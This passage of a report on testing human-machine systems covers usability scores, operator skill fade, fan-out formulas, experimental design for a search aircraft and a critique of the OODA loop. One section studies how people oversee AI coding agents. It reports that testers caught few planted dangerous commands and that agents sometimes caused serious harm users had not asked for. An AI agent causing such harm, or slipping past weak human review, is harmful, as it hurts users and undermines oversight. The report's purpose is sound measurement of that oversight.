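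The tools in the Department of Defense guidebook include the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire with ten statements that users rate from 1 to 5. Each of the five favourable statements scores the rating minus 1, and each of the five unfavourable ones scores 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. An operator who earns 16 points on the favourable statements and 14 on the unfavourable ones scores 30 × 2.5 = 75.

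That score covers the whole interface, so an interface can score well even if the abort command is two menus down. Testers should also make unannounced requests to abort while operators are wearing the gloves they would wear at sea, and record how long operators take to find the command and how often they press something else first.

Automation often increases the training operators need, because they have to understand both the task and the machine. Hawley criticises Patriot training before 2003 for treating success in routine drills as proof that a crew was ready. The Army has since added false tracks and misidentified aircraft to the training. But Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as planned.

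A test of training should include failures that the operators have never practised. If 22 of 24 operators handle a familiar sensor fault correctly but only 11 of them handle an unfamiliar one, many of them have learned a procedure but not how the machine works. More practice on the familiar fault would raise the first figure but might not change the second.

Skills also fade when people stop using them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on Patriot's tactical control officers. The officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". The Army attributed this to narrow training rather than automation, but supervising an automatic system can have the same effect. Hawley notes that pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls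 also lose proficiency, and that simulator sessions only partly help because extreme situations are hard to reproduce.

To measure skill loss, testers need a score from the end of training and another after a period of normal work. They should test different operators at one, three and six months, because each test would refresh an operator's skills before the next. Scoring manual flying, memory for procedures and recognition of faults separately helps show which skills an operator needs to practise. For example, an operator may still fly smoothly after six months but no longer recognise a false track.

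## How many systems can one operator supervise?

An operator who supervises several machines has to divide her attention, and while she helps one of them the others carry on without her. Researchers estimate how many she can run from two times:

- **Neglect time** is how long a system performs acceptably without her attention.
- **Interaction time** is how long she must attend to it to get it performing well again.

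The number of systems she can run at once is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from the share of an operator's time that one robot demands. If a robot takes up a fifth of her time, she can run five. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the same formula, where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time:

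FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose each search aircraft can fly usefully on its own for 300 seconds and then needs 50 seconds of the operator's attention. Fan-out is 300 ÷ 50 + 1 = 7, because the operator can attend to six other aircraft before the first needs attention again.

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If she also runs a rescue boat that takes 120 seconds per interaction, she can manage only four aircraft. Attending to the boat and three aircraft while neglecting the fourth takes 120 + 3 × 50 = 270 seconds. Adding a fifth aircraft would raise that to 320 seconds, which is longer than an aircraft's neglect time.

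### Measuring the two times

Neglect time depends on what level of performance testers count as acceptable. If an aircraft's search slowly drifts off its pattern, a strict limit on drift might give a neglect time of two minutes, while a loose limit might give ten. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, so testers also have to report how much work gets done.

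Testers can measure how long a robot works without attention in two ways. They can give it a random task and time how long it makes progress alone, or they can watch real use and record the time until the robot falters or the user steps in. The second method is more realistic, but a user who distrusts the robot will step in early and make it look less capable. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later calculated the number of robots one operator can supervise using activity time, which is how long a robot actually works between commands.

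Interaction time is harder to measure because most of the effort is mental. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly and calculating interaction time from it. Testers give the operator more robots than she can handle, then count at regular intervals how many are performing acceptably. If an average of five search aircraft are performing acceptably, interaction time is 300 ÷ (5 − 1) = 75 seconds. If mouse clicks account for only 50 of those seconds, she may be spending the other 25 choosing which aircraft to help and working out what is wrong with it.

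### Correcting for waiting time

The basic formula assumes that help arrives as soon as an aircraft needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

The waiting time has two parts. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because she has lost situational awareness and doesn't realise that it needs her. Suppose a trial with the search aircraft finds an average queue of 20 seconds and an average delay from lost awareness of 30 seconds:

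| Waits included | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 ÷ 50 + 1 | 7.0 |
| Queue only | 300 ÷ 70 + 1 | 5.3 |
| Lost awareness only | 300 ÷ 80 + 1 | 4.8 |
| Both | 300 ÷ 100 + 1 | 4.0 |

The waits lower the estimate by 43%.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. One session had seven events that required a change of plan, and another had 13. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to solve a vehicle's problem once they had selected it. Waits in the queue for the operator's attention averaged 35.0 seconds, and waits caused by the operator's loss of awareness averaged 263.7 seconds. In the busier session, correcting for these waits reduced predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator.

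The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became fixated on improving the future schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. Only three people used each version, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

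The correction probably overstates the effect of queues. While one aircraft waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula has already counted that time as interaction time. Delays from lost awareness aren't counted twice, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded them only when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing. But an operator who had seen the problem and was thinking about it before she clicked would also have counted as unaware. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a rough limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

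### When several aircraft need help at once

The basic formula assumes that seven aircraft need help one after another, exactly 50 seconds apart. In practice, three may need help at once and then none for several minutes. The table below keeps the same two average times but lets both vary at random, using a standard queueing model with exponential distributions. The model does not account for lost awareness.

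| Aircraft | Operator busy | Average wait in queue | Average number performing acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 27 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 41 s | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 79 s | 4.9 |
| 8 | 88% | 106 s | 5.3 |

With seven aircraft, the operator is idle 19% of the time, yet each aircraft waits well over a minute for help. Testers therefore can't use waiting times from a trial with four aircraft to predict those with seven. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, the operator could supervise five of these aircraft but not six, because six would keep the operator busy 74% of the time.

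Researchers disagree about whether fan-out is an upper limit on team size. Cummings and Mitchell treat it as one, but *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the maximum team is always at least as large as fan-out. Both can be right because they judge the team differently. An eighth aircraft adds the work of about 0.4 of an aircraft but makes all the others wait longer. The extra work is worth the longer waits when robots are surveying a field, but not when a swimmer is drifting out of view.

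The order in which the operator helps the robots also affects performance. In the same paper's simulations, robots covered ground much faster under a better scheduling rule than when the operator served them in order of arrival. Fan-out counts every request equally, though some are far more urgent than others. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that neglecting a high-priority task can be catastrophic. Testers should therefore report waiting times separately for each kind of request, such as when one aircraft is about to cross a helicopter's path and another needs a new search sector.

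Software can choose which aircraft the operator attends to next, but it can choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich note that if the software ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even though the best decision is to abandon it.

Each time the operator switches to a different aircraft, she also needs time to work out where it is, what it was doing and why it needs attention. Olsen and Goodrich think this switching time is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up. A trial with a single aircraft will miss part of this delay. If switching adds 10 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls from 7 to 6, even before counting any time that aircraft spend waiting in a queue. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure switching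 time separately because their logs recorded which vehicle an operator had selected but not when she had understood its situation.

The formula also assumes that the robots are independent. If two search aircraft share a sector, a late decision about one can leave the other searching the wrong area.

### What simulators have shown

Cummings and Mitchell's review of earlier simulations found that operators controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The range is wide partly because the operator's job varied. Someone who steers by hand can control fewer vehicles than someone who only sets goals. A claim that one person can control 12 aircraft therefore means little without details of the task, the level of autonomy and how well all 12 performed.

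Some systems estimate the operator's workload while running. *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) proposes four workload levels for a prototype in which one person supervises a dozen simulated aircraft guarding an airbase. The lowest level applies when the operator has sent no recent commands, the second when she has sent at least one, the third when there has been one alarm, and the fourth when there have been several. Saget and colleagues treat inactivity as a sign of a quiet patrol, whereas Cummings and Mitchell treated it as lost awareness if a vehicle needed help. Testers can distinguish the two only if they know the vehicles' state as well as the operator's actions.

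Researchers are still revising the formula. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced a model that they report is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

### How long software agents run between human inputs

People who use AI coding agents have a similar supervisory job. The user makes a request, and the agent edits files and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sampled 13 million sessions with the coding agent GitHub Copilot from June 2026. The sessions contained 761 million calls to a language model, or about 59 per session, with sparse input from users.

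Three other sources report how long an agent works on each request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's records of its agent, Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, and timed the ones that used Claude Code. *TraceLab* (2026) examined another set of coding-agent records.

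| Source | Median run | Longest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 45 s | 1 in 1,000 lasted over 45 min in early January |
| Baumann and colleagues | About 20 s | 1 in 1,000 lasts 55 min or more |
| *TraceLab* | About 38 s | 1 in 100 lasts nearly 44 min or more |

Most runs are short, but the longest have been getting longer. Anthropic's figure for the longest 1 in 1,000 runs was under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, rose to a peak in January, and then fell somewhat. In the *TraceLab* records, the mean run lasts about four minutes, but half the agents would be waiting for their user within 40 seconds, so a fan-out estimate based on the mean would be misleading.

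Many users now run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's agent, Codex, over a week in June 2026. About a third of users outside OpenAI had two or more agents running at the same time at least once. Inside the company, 28.6% of users ran five or more at some point during the week. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the heaviest 1% averaged about 71 hours or more a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

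Fan-out and neglect time both require the system to be performing acceptably, whereas a usage log records only that it was running, so these figures do not measure fan-out and the run times do not measure neglect time. An agent that misunderstood the request in its third minute and worked for another 40 would count as a 43-minute run. The logs also don't measure strain on the user. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users say they feel "mentally fried" from supervising several agents, but this evidence is anecdotal.

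### How often people approve, interrupt or skip the review

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action by default, though users could switch this off. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single runs of the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to monitoring and stepping in when needed. It acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

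Independent data support some of these findings. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. But the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted, especially on complex tasks. The developers in the independent study were early adopters who shared their sessions publicly, which may explain some of the difference.

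Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made automated checking the default on several paid plans, so software, rather than the user, now reviews most of those actions.

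To support the change, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

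Adding the testers to the software would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 that the software missed. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the software blocked in this test. Even so, the testers' low catch rate is strong evidence that asking a person for approval doesn't guarantee that they really check the command.

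### What usage logs can't show

The 97% approval rate alone, like the search operator's overall acceptance rate, doesn't show whether the requests users rejected were the dangerous ones.

Interruptions are just as ambiguous. Frequent interruptions may mean that the user is watching closely or that the agent keeps going wrong, and a user who never interrupts may have a good agent or may not be watching. Logs can also miss later checks. Anthropic notes that a person may review an agent's work afterward in a system that the company can't see. For example, a developer might approve every action without reading it and then examine all the code before releasing it.

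Tracking what happens to the work after the session gives better evidence. Baumann and colleagues found that when the agent wrote virtually all the code that developers saved to their projects, developers kept 65.0% of the agent's output, compared with 55.9% when person and agent wrote the code together. The higher rate could mean that the code was better or that developers checked it less. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the agent-written code and 0.15 in the shared code, which makes better code a less likely explanation. But developers chose how to work on each project, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of software they were writing. The scanner also finds only the flaws it has rules for.

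Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checking. Another AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen which kind of checking to use, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. If an agent did something harmful that neither the user nor the safety systems noticed, the session would be left out of the comparison and would look like a success.

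## How should a test be designed so that its results hold in use?

Users of Claude Code chose how closely to supervise the agent, whereas in a designed test the testers randomly assign people to supervision arrangements. Such tests are less common than they should be. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out that testers have concentrated on the technical product and neglected its integration with operators.

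A test plan starts from a decision someone has to make. Suppose a coastguard is about to buy the search aircraft and must choose whether it diverts only if the operator approves, or diverts after ten seconds unless she vetoes. The team wants to know how many survivors the aircraft reaches in time and how many useless diversions it makes under each rule. The software's detection rate would be easier to measure, but the think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate with its performance in operations.

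### What to compare

The team needs four conditions. The last column follows the emphasis that the Department of Defense guidebook gives to each operator role.

| Condition | Who decides on a diversion | What else to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | She watches the video with the detection software off | Her accuracy and speed without help |
| Software alone | The aircraft diverts whenever it detects a person | Whether it stays within its instructions |
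| Together, approval | The aircraft waits for her approval | Whether the screen supports an informed choice |
| Together, veto | The aircraft goes ahead unless she objects | Whether it detects its own faults and alerts her, and whether she responds well |

If the team tested only the two joint conditions, it could find that the aircraft reached 75% of survivors without knowing whether the software alone would have reached 80%. The software alone might well do better, because a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

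The guidebook recommends comparing a machine with established standards of human proficiency, but warns that suitable standards may not exist. There is no standard for this job, so the team has to measure how well operators do it without the machine.

The software-alone condition needs no operators, so the team can run it thousands of times in simulation. The guidebook advises using these runs to find the conditions in which the AI is certain to fail or certain to succeed, and leaving those conditions out of expensive trials. That makes sense for testing the AI, but a team testing the operator should keep some conditions in which the AI is certain to fail, because the operator is there to catch those failures.

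The scenes must also be new to the software. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires test data that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see. If the software had trained on the test scenes, it would make fewer mistakes than it would in use, and the test would understate the operator's usefulness.

### Factors, operators and order

The team varies the operator's role, her workload (a quiet or a busy radio), the communication delay (half a second or three seconds) and whether the software's recommendation is right. With two settings each, these four factors make 16 combinations. Adding sea state and the number of aircraft, also with two settings each, would make 64. Statisticians can choose a balanced set of 16 from those 64 that still separates each factor's own effect, but some of the joint effects of pairs of factors will be mixed together.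 The team has to make sure that it can still separate the joint effect it cares about most, that of role and workload, since a veto may work well only when the radio is quiet.

Each operator keeps one role throughout, because someone who has spent a morning letting diversions go ahead might carry that habit into the approval role. Workload and delay can vary from mission to mission, so that the team can compare the same operator's results at different levels of each.

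In this plan, 84 operators take part, 42 in each role. Each flies seven missions over two days:

- **Opening mission:** the software works perfectly for 40 minutes and then proposes a diversion to a plastic drum.
- **Four missions with the software:** these cover the combinations of workload and delay. Each has 25 recommendations, five of them wrong.
- **Two missions without the software:** one is quiet and one is busy.

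Operators improve with practice and get tired over a long day. If everyone flew the busy missions last, the team couldn't separate these effects from the effect of workload. The team therefore varies the order of the last six missions between operators. With the missions labelled A to F, the first order is A B F C E D. Replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and F with A, gives the second order, B C A D F E. Repeating this step gives six orders in all. Across the six orders, each mission appears once in every position and comes right after every other mission exactly once. Seven operators in each role fly each order.

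### Finding ordinary operators

Developers like to demonstrate a system with their best crews, and experienced test operators are easier to book than people with a full-time job at sea. Such crews know the software's weaknesses and may catch errors that an ordinary operator would miss. The test team should instead choose operators at random from the rosters of the stations that will receive the aircraft, including night shifts and recent recruits. The operators should get the same training course that the coastguard will provide, without extra coaching from the developers. The team should then report results by experience level, since some groups may struggle even when the average is good.

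It would be easy to recruit 84 students instead, but their results might not carry over to professionals. In laboratory studies, more automation commonly helps under normal conditions and hurts when the automation fails. Researchers still disagree about whether this also holds for qualified professionals in realistic simulators, partly because studies of professionals tend to be too small to settle the question.

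### The first unexpected failure

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) reports that operators sometimes rely too much on automation because it has worked for a long time without failing. Once they have seen it fail, they watch it more closely. The 20 wrong recommendations in the later missions therefore measure how well operators cope when they already expect mistakes. The drum at the end of the opening mission, which can surprise each operator only once, is the best guide to what will happen in service.

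This is why the plan needs so many people. Suppose 60% of operators would stop the first wrong diversion in the approval role and 30% in the veto role. The team needs 42 people per role to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With 12 per role, the chance falls below one in three, however many missions each person flies.

The surprise is also easy to spoil. Before the trial, the team tells operators that the software can make mistakes, as they would learn in training, but not when one will happen. The team varies the length of the opening mission by a few minutes, tests colleagues from the same station within a short period, and asks them not to discuss the trial until everyone has finished. Afterwards, it tells the operators what it did and why.

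Anthropic's trial of planted dangerous commands in Claude Code used this kind of design on a working product. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% rejection rate is fairly precise, and the true rate for testers like these probably lies between about 12% and 16%. If three of only 20 testers had rejected the command, the plausible range would have been 3% to 38%. Each tester met the command only once, so the fall in rejections during the session comes from comparing different people. To measure such a decline, a team should assign the timing of the command at random.

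The kind of failure also affects how quickly people notice it. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reviewed experiments in which people steered a marker on a screen and the controls suddenly became more sensitive or worked in reverse. The time people took to notice varied widely in one study, but in an earlier one they noticed quickly, probably because the marker soon went far off course. An aircraft that turns sharply the wrong way is easier to notice than one that quietly skips part of its sector. Only one of these failures can be a person's first surprise, so the team should choose the failure that would do the most harm in service, or recruit another group to test the other.

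### Treating one person's answers as related

In the four later missions with the software, the 42 operators in each role judge 20 wrong recommendations each, which gives 840 judgments per role. These give less information than 840 judgments from different people would, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. As an example of how people differ, the abstract of *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* notes that earlier research found considerable variation between participants in cognitive lock-up, a delay in responding to one failure after another.

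A standard formula gives the approximate loss of information, where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

effective sample size = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.2, the 840 answers give only as much precision as 840 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 175 independent ones. Doubling the number of wrong recommendations per person would raise that only to 191, while doubling the number of operators would raise it to 350. This loss of precision affects the average in each role and the comparison between roles. Comparisons between quiet and busy missions lose less precision because each operator flies both.

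An analyst who ignored the relationship would report far too much certainty. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which gives each operator her own starting level. If *p* is the chance that an operator stops a wrong diversion, the model is:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b₁(veto) + b₂(busy) + b₃(long delay) + b₄(veto and busy) + operator + scene

Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The operator term is positive for people who catch more errors than average, and the scene term accounts for some drums looking more like swimmers than others. b₄ shows whether a busy radio reduces error-catching more in the veto role.

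If *a* is 0 and b₂ is −1.1, an average operator in the approval role, with a short delay and an average scene, stops 50% of wrong diversions on a quiet mission and 25% on a busy one. An operator whose own term is +1 stops 73% and 48%. Response times need a different model that can include trials in which the operator never responded, but it should have the same operator term.

The team writes down the model and its main comparison before the trial begins. Otherwise it could try several analyses afterwards and report the one with the most striking result.

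### Reading the results

Here are some invented results:

| Condition | Survivors reached in time | Useless diversions per mission | First wrong diversion stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 58% | 0.5 | – |
| Software alone | 72% | 3.0 | – |
| Together, approval | 75% | 1.2 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Together, veto | 81% | 2.1 | 13 of 42 (31%) |

The aircraft reaches more survivors when the operator has the veto role, because it doesn't wait for a busy operator. An operator in the approval role is better at stopping unexpected mistakes. For a sea search, most people would accept an extra useless diversion per mission to reach more survivors. If the same software chose targets for a weapon, they would weigh the last column much more heavily.

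The two groups differ by 29 percentage points, but the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 49.

### Keeping awareness questions away from the clock

The team also wants to know whether operators understood the situation, but SAGAT's freezes would interrupt the work the team is timing, and SPAM's questions would add to that work.

The simplest remedy is to keep the seven timed missions free of questions and add an eighth mission with freezes for questions. By then, however, every operator has seen the software fail, so the team can also freeze the first mission once, just after the operator has stopped the drum diversion or let it go ahead. Questions asked at that point can't change how she responded, but her answers will reflect what she knew after the failure rather than before it.

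### Linking logs, ratings and interviews

Suppose three operators each approve the diversion to the drum within two seconds. Their logs look the same, but their ratings and interviews don't:

| Operator | Trust in the software (1–7) | Explanation in the interview | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | She thought the software had checked a heat image, but the aircraft has no heat camera | Training on how the software works |
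| 19 | 3 | She was on the radio and wanted to clear the screen | Fewer calls, or alerts that can wait |
| 31 | 6 | She saw a drum but thought "approve" only meant saving the image | A clearer label on the button |

A designer could not detect any of these problems from the average trust rating, which is 5. The team can find them only if it stores each operator's log, ratings and interview under a code unique to that operator, along with the mission number and what happened to the survivor.

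Logs don't record an operator's reasons, and her ratings can't reflect what she didn't notice. Interviews can reveal a misunderstanding that nobody thought to ask about, but people forget, and they may invent a sensible reason for something they did by habit. The team should interview each operator soon after the mission, before telling her that the shape was a drum. They should play back the recording and ask what she was thinking at the time.

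### Recording what the machine was doing

An operator can respond late because she is slow or because the machine's output was late or misleading. In the three trials below, the aircraft had to start its turn within 40 seconds, and the operator approved after 44 seconds each time. All times are in seconds from the moment the dummy came into view.

| | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C |
|---|---|---|---|
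| Software detects the shape | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Software's own estimate | 85% person | 85% person | 48% person, 52% debris |
| Software releases the alert | 2.0 | 29.0 | 2.0 |
| Alert appears on the screen | 3.5 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Label on the screen | Person, 85% | Person, 85% | Debris |
| Operator approves | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Operator's own time | 40.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 |

Only trial A shows a slow human response to a good alert. In trial B, the software held the alert back for 27 seconds because it had ranked another shape higher, and the operator then answered fairly quickly. In trial C, the screen displayed only the likelier label, so the operator had to work out that the software had rated the two labels almost equally likely. A screen recording would show the late alert in trial B but not whether the camera, the detector or the ranking had caused it.

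The guidebook calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. It can help testers tell a coding error from a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. It also adds engineering work, produces a lot of data and may still not explain what a learned component is doing. The team should therefore decide early which values to save. For the search aircraft, these would include every detection with its confidence, the ranking of alerts, the exact contents of the screen and the software version.

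In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) recommend building the recorder into the system so that it also collects data during exercises and real missions. They note that testers can't infer how a black-box system will behave in untested situations. If the records show that glare lowers the software's confidence, the team can expect trouble at sunset even if it flew every trial at noon.

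### Simulators, mixed trials and sea trials

Military testers describe the parts of a trial as live (real equipment in a real place), virtual (a simulated system that real people often operate) or constructive (entities that exist only in software). The three settings below combine them differently:

| Setting | Use in this plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | All 84 operators, with staged failures | No real glare, noise, seasickness or danger |
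| Mixed trial | 12 new operators on a ship with the real aircraft, while software adds a simulated helicopter and some of the swimmers | Artificial images may look wrong, and linking the parts is difficult |
| Sea trial | Six new operators searching for floating dummies with the complete system | Few failures, changing weather and high cost |

The manual requires testers to combine live systems with simulation to explore failures safely. In the mixed trial, the aircraft can descend across the path of a simulated helicopter. According to the guidebook, tests with a person in or on the loop often need simulated or controlled settings, while tests of a system that runs without oversight may need more realistic and changeable ones.

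The guidebook's general approach is to do many cheap runs and check them against a few realistic ones. The team should compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose operators open an alert after a median of 3 seconds in the simulator and 3.5 on the ship, but the slowest tenth take more than 9 seconds in the simulator and more than 25 on the ship. The medians are close, but the simulator is missing whatever delays people at sea. The team might add glare and engine noise to the simulator and repeat the missions in which the time margin was small.

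Before a real aircraft flies, the team should also do a hazard analysis. According to the guidebook, Bowers and Thomas's team did one before machine-learning software flew the XQ-58A. They found 50 safety-critical issues beyond those that the required safety processes had identified, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. That is a strong result for a real system, but it came from an expert review with no sample of operators, so it can't show how often a remote pilot would notice a fault or respond in time.

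Some failures are too dangerous to stage live and too complicated to simulate believably. For systems that can fail in these ways, Porter and colleagues suggest copying how hospitals train doctors. The system starts with its least risky work under supervision and is given more freedom as it proves safe. The search aircraft could enter service in the approval role while its software records when it would have diverted under the veto rule. After a year, the coastguard would know how good those decisions were in real searches, but not how well operators would use a veto, because none of them would have had one.

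### When the software changes

A test result applies to the version of the system that the team tested. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes and unpredictable outputs make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The team should therefore freeze the software during the trial. If the software keeps learning between missions, the last operator will use a different version from the first.

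Even an update that improves the software can make the operator's test results out of date. Suppose an update raises the detection rate for people in dark clothing from 70% to 90% but lowers the rate for people in orange lifejackets from 95% to 85%. Experienced operators will keep searching the video for people in dark clothing and trusting the software to find those in lifejackets, although it is now more likely to miss people in lifejackets. Operators may also become less watchful if an update makes errors rarer.

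The manual requires testers to track versions, identify how performance has changed and relate the changes to earlier tests. It also requires criteria for retesting after a system enters service. For the search aircraft, the coastguard could rerun the scenes that test the software alone after every update, since these need no operators. It would repeat the human trials if an update changed the timing of alerts or the look of the screen, or caused new kinds of mistakes. The performance of unchanged software can also drift, for example when a system tested in summer is first used over winter seas, so the coastguard should check a sample of real searches each season.

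Repeating the opening mission requires new operators, because those who took part before will be expecting the drum.

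## Is the four-stage loop a sound basis for measurement?

According to Grant and Kooter's *Comparing OODA & other models as Operational View C2 Architecture* (2005), Boyd based the loop on observations of fighter pilots in combat, and he was interested in strategy rather than the design of command systems. Armed forces later adopted the loop as their usual model of command and control. Grant and Kooter recommend reviewing it critically before building a command system around it. The same caution applies to tests, since Boyd did not devise the loop as a measuring instrument.

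### Boyd's full diagram

In the full diagram of the loop in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, orientation combines a person's cultural traditions, genetic heritage and previous experience with new information and their analysis of it. Besides the feedback to earlier stages, the diagram has two arrows labelled "implicit guidance and control" that start at orientation. One goes back to observation, because orientation influences where the person looks, and the other goes straight to action, bypassing the decision.

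The arrow that bypasses the decision makes measurement difficult for testers. An experienced search operator who sees a helicopter crossing the aircraft's path may press "abort" at once. She has recognised the situation and acted on it, so there may be no separate decision to time. Boyd wanted people to work this way. Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), a blog post about the diagram, explains that people build their mental models through a circular process but should rely on this implicit link as much as possible when they face a thinking opponent. If the most skilled operators do work this way, their decision stage will be the hardest to find.

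The psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes similar behaviour. Experienced people recognise a familiar kind of situation and take the first action that seems workable, without comparing options. Schmitt's *OODA Versus RPD* treats Klein's model as an account of how people think and Boyd's as an account of conflict.

Testers can still judge a choice they can't time separately. They can measure the interval from the helicopter's appearance to the abort command, and include scenes in which the habitual response is wrong. In one scene, the helicopter might be far above the aircraft, so that aborting would only lose a survivor. But testers shouldn't make the operator describe the situation and confirm her choice before the button works. That would add a decision stage that exists only in the test, and would probably slow the best operators most.

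### Stages that overlap

Both people and machines can overlap the loop's stages. NASA's remote pilots called air traffic control while they were already entering a manoeuvre. In Blaha's account, a machine observes its own activity continuously and may make several decisions in parallel.

This makes it hard to predict how much time a faster stage would save. Suppose the search operator requests a second image, which takes eight seconds to arrive, and spends the first five seconds of the wait studying the first image. A clearer display cuts this orienting time from five seconds to two, but her total time stays the same because she still has to wait eight seconds for the second image.

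Testers can log when each activity starts and ends, and allow the activities to overlap. They can then speed up one activity and check whether the total time falls. If they force the stage times to add up to the total, they will conclude that a new display saved time when it didn't.

### Speed as a goal

Blaha considers it superficial to read Boyd, as many do, as saying that whoever completes the loop faster wins. People can process information only so fast, and the greater advantage comes from understanding another person's decisions well enough to predict them. The search operator has a deadline rather than an opponent. Once she can reliably meet it, responding faster helps mainly if it gives her time for something else, such as a second look.

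Acting faster can even do harm when a command's effects take time to appear. Suppose an operator orders a 10-degree turn, and three seconds pass before she can see the aircraft respond. After two seconds she assumes the command failed and orders another 10 degrees. The aircraft turns 20 degrees, a mistake a slower operator would have avoided.

Software can also revise its recommendations faster than the operator can check them. If it issues a new version every four seconds and she needs six seconds to check one, every recommendation she approves will already be out of date. Testers should therefore log which version she read and which version the aircraft carried out.

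Berndt Brehmer, a researcher on command and control, proposed a dynamic OODA loop in 2005 that explicitly accounts for delays. According to Blaha, it combines Boyd's loop with a model of dynamic decision-making, in which a person makes a series of decisions while the situation changes. Testers who adopted it would record when the operator sent a command, and also when the command took effect and when she could see the result.

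Even in missile defence, where speed matters far more, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have done better to wait.

### Failures that stage scores miss

Suppose a team tests the four stages separately on the same 100 scenes, and each stage fails in ten of them, for a score of 90%. The whole cycle should succeed in 90 scenes if all four stages fail in the same ten, but in only 60 if every failure falls in a different scene. An operator who recovers from an early mistake by looking again could improve either result.

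Separate scores for the operator and the software have the same weakness. In this invented example, each finds 80 of 100 swimmers, and a swimmer counts as found if either of them spots him:

| Who finds the swimmer | They miss different swimmers | They miss the same swimmers |
|---|---|---|
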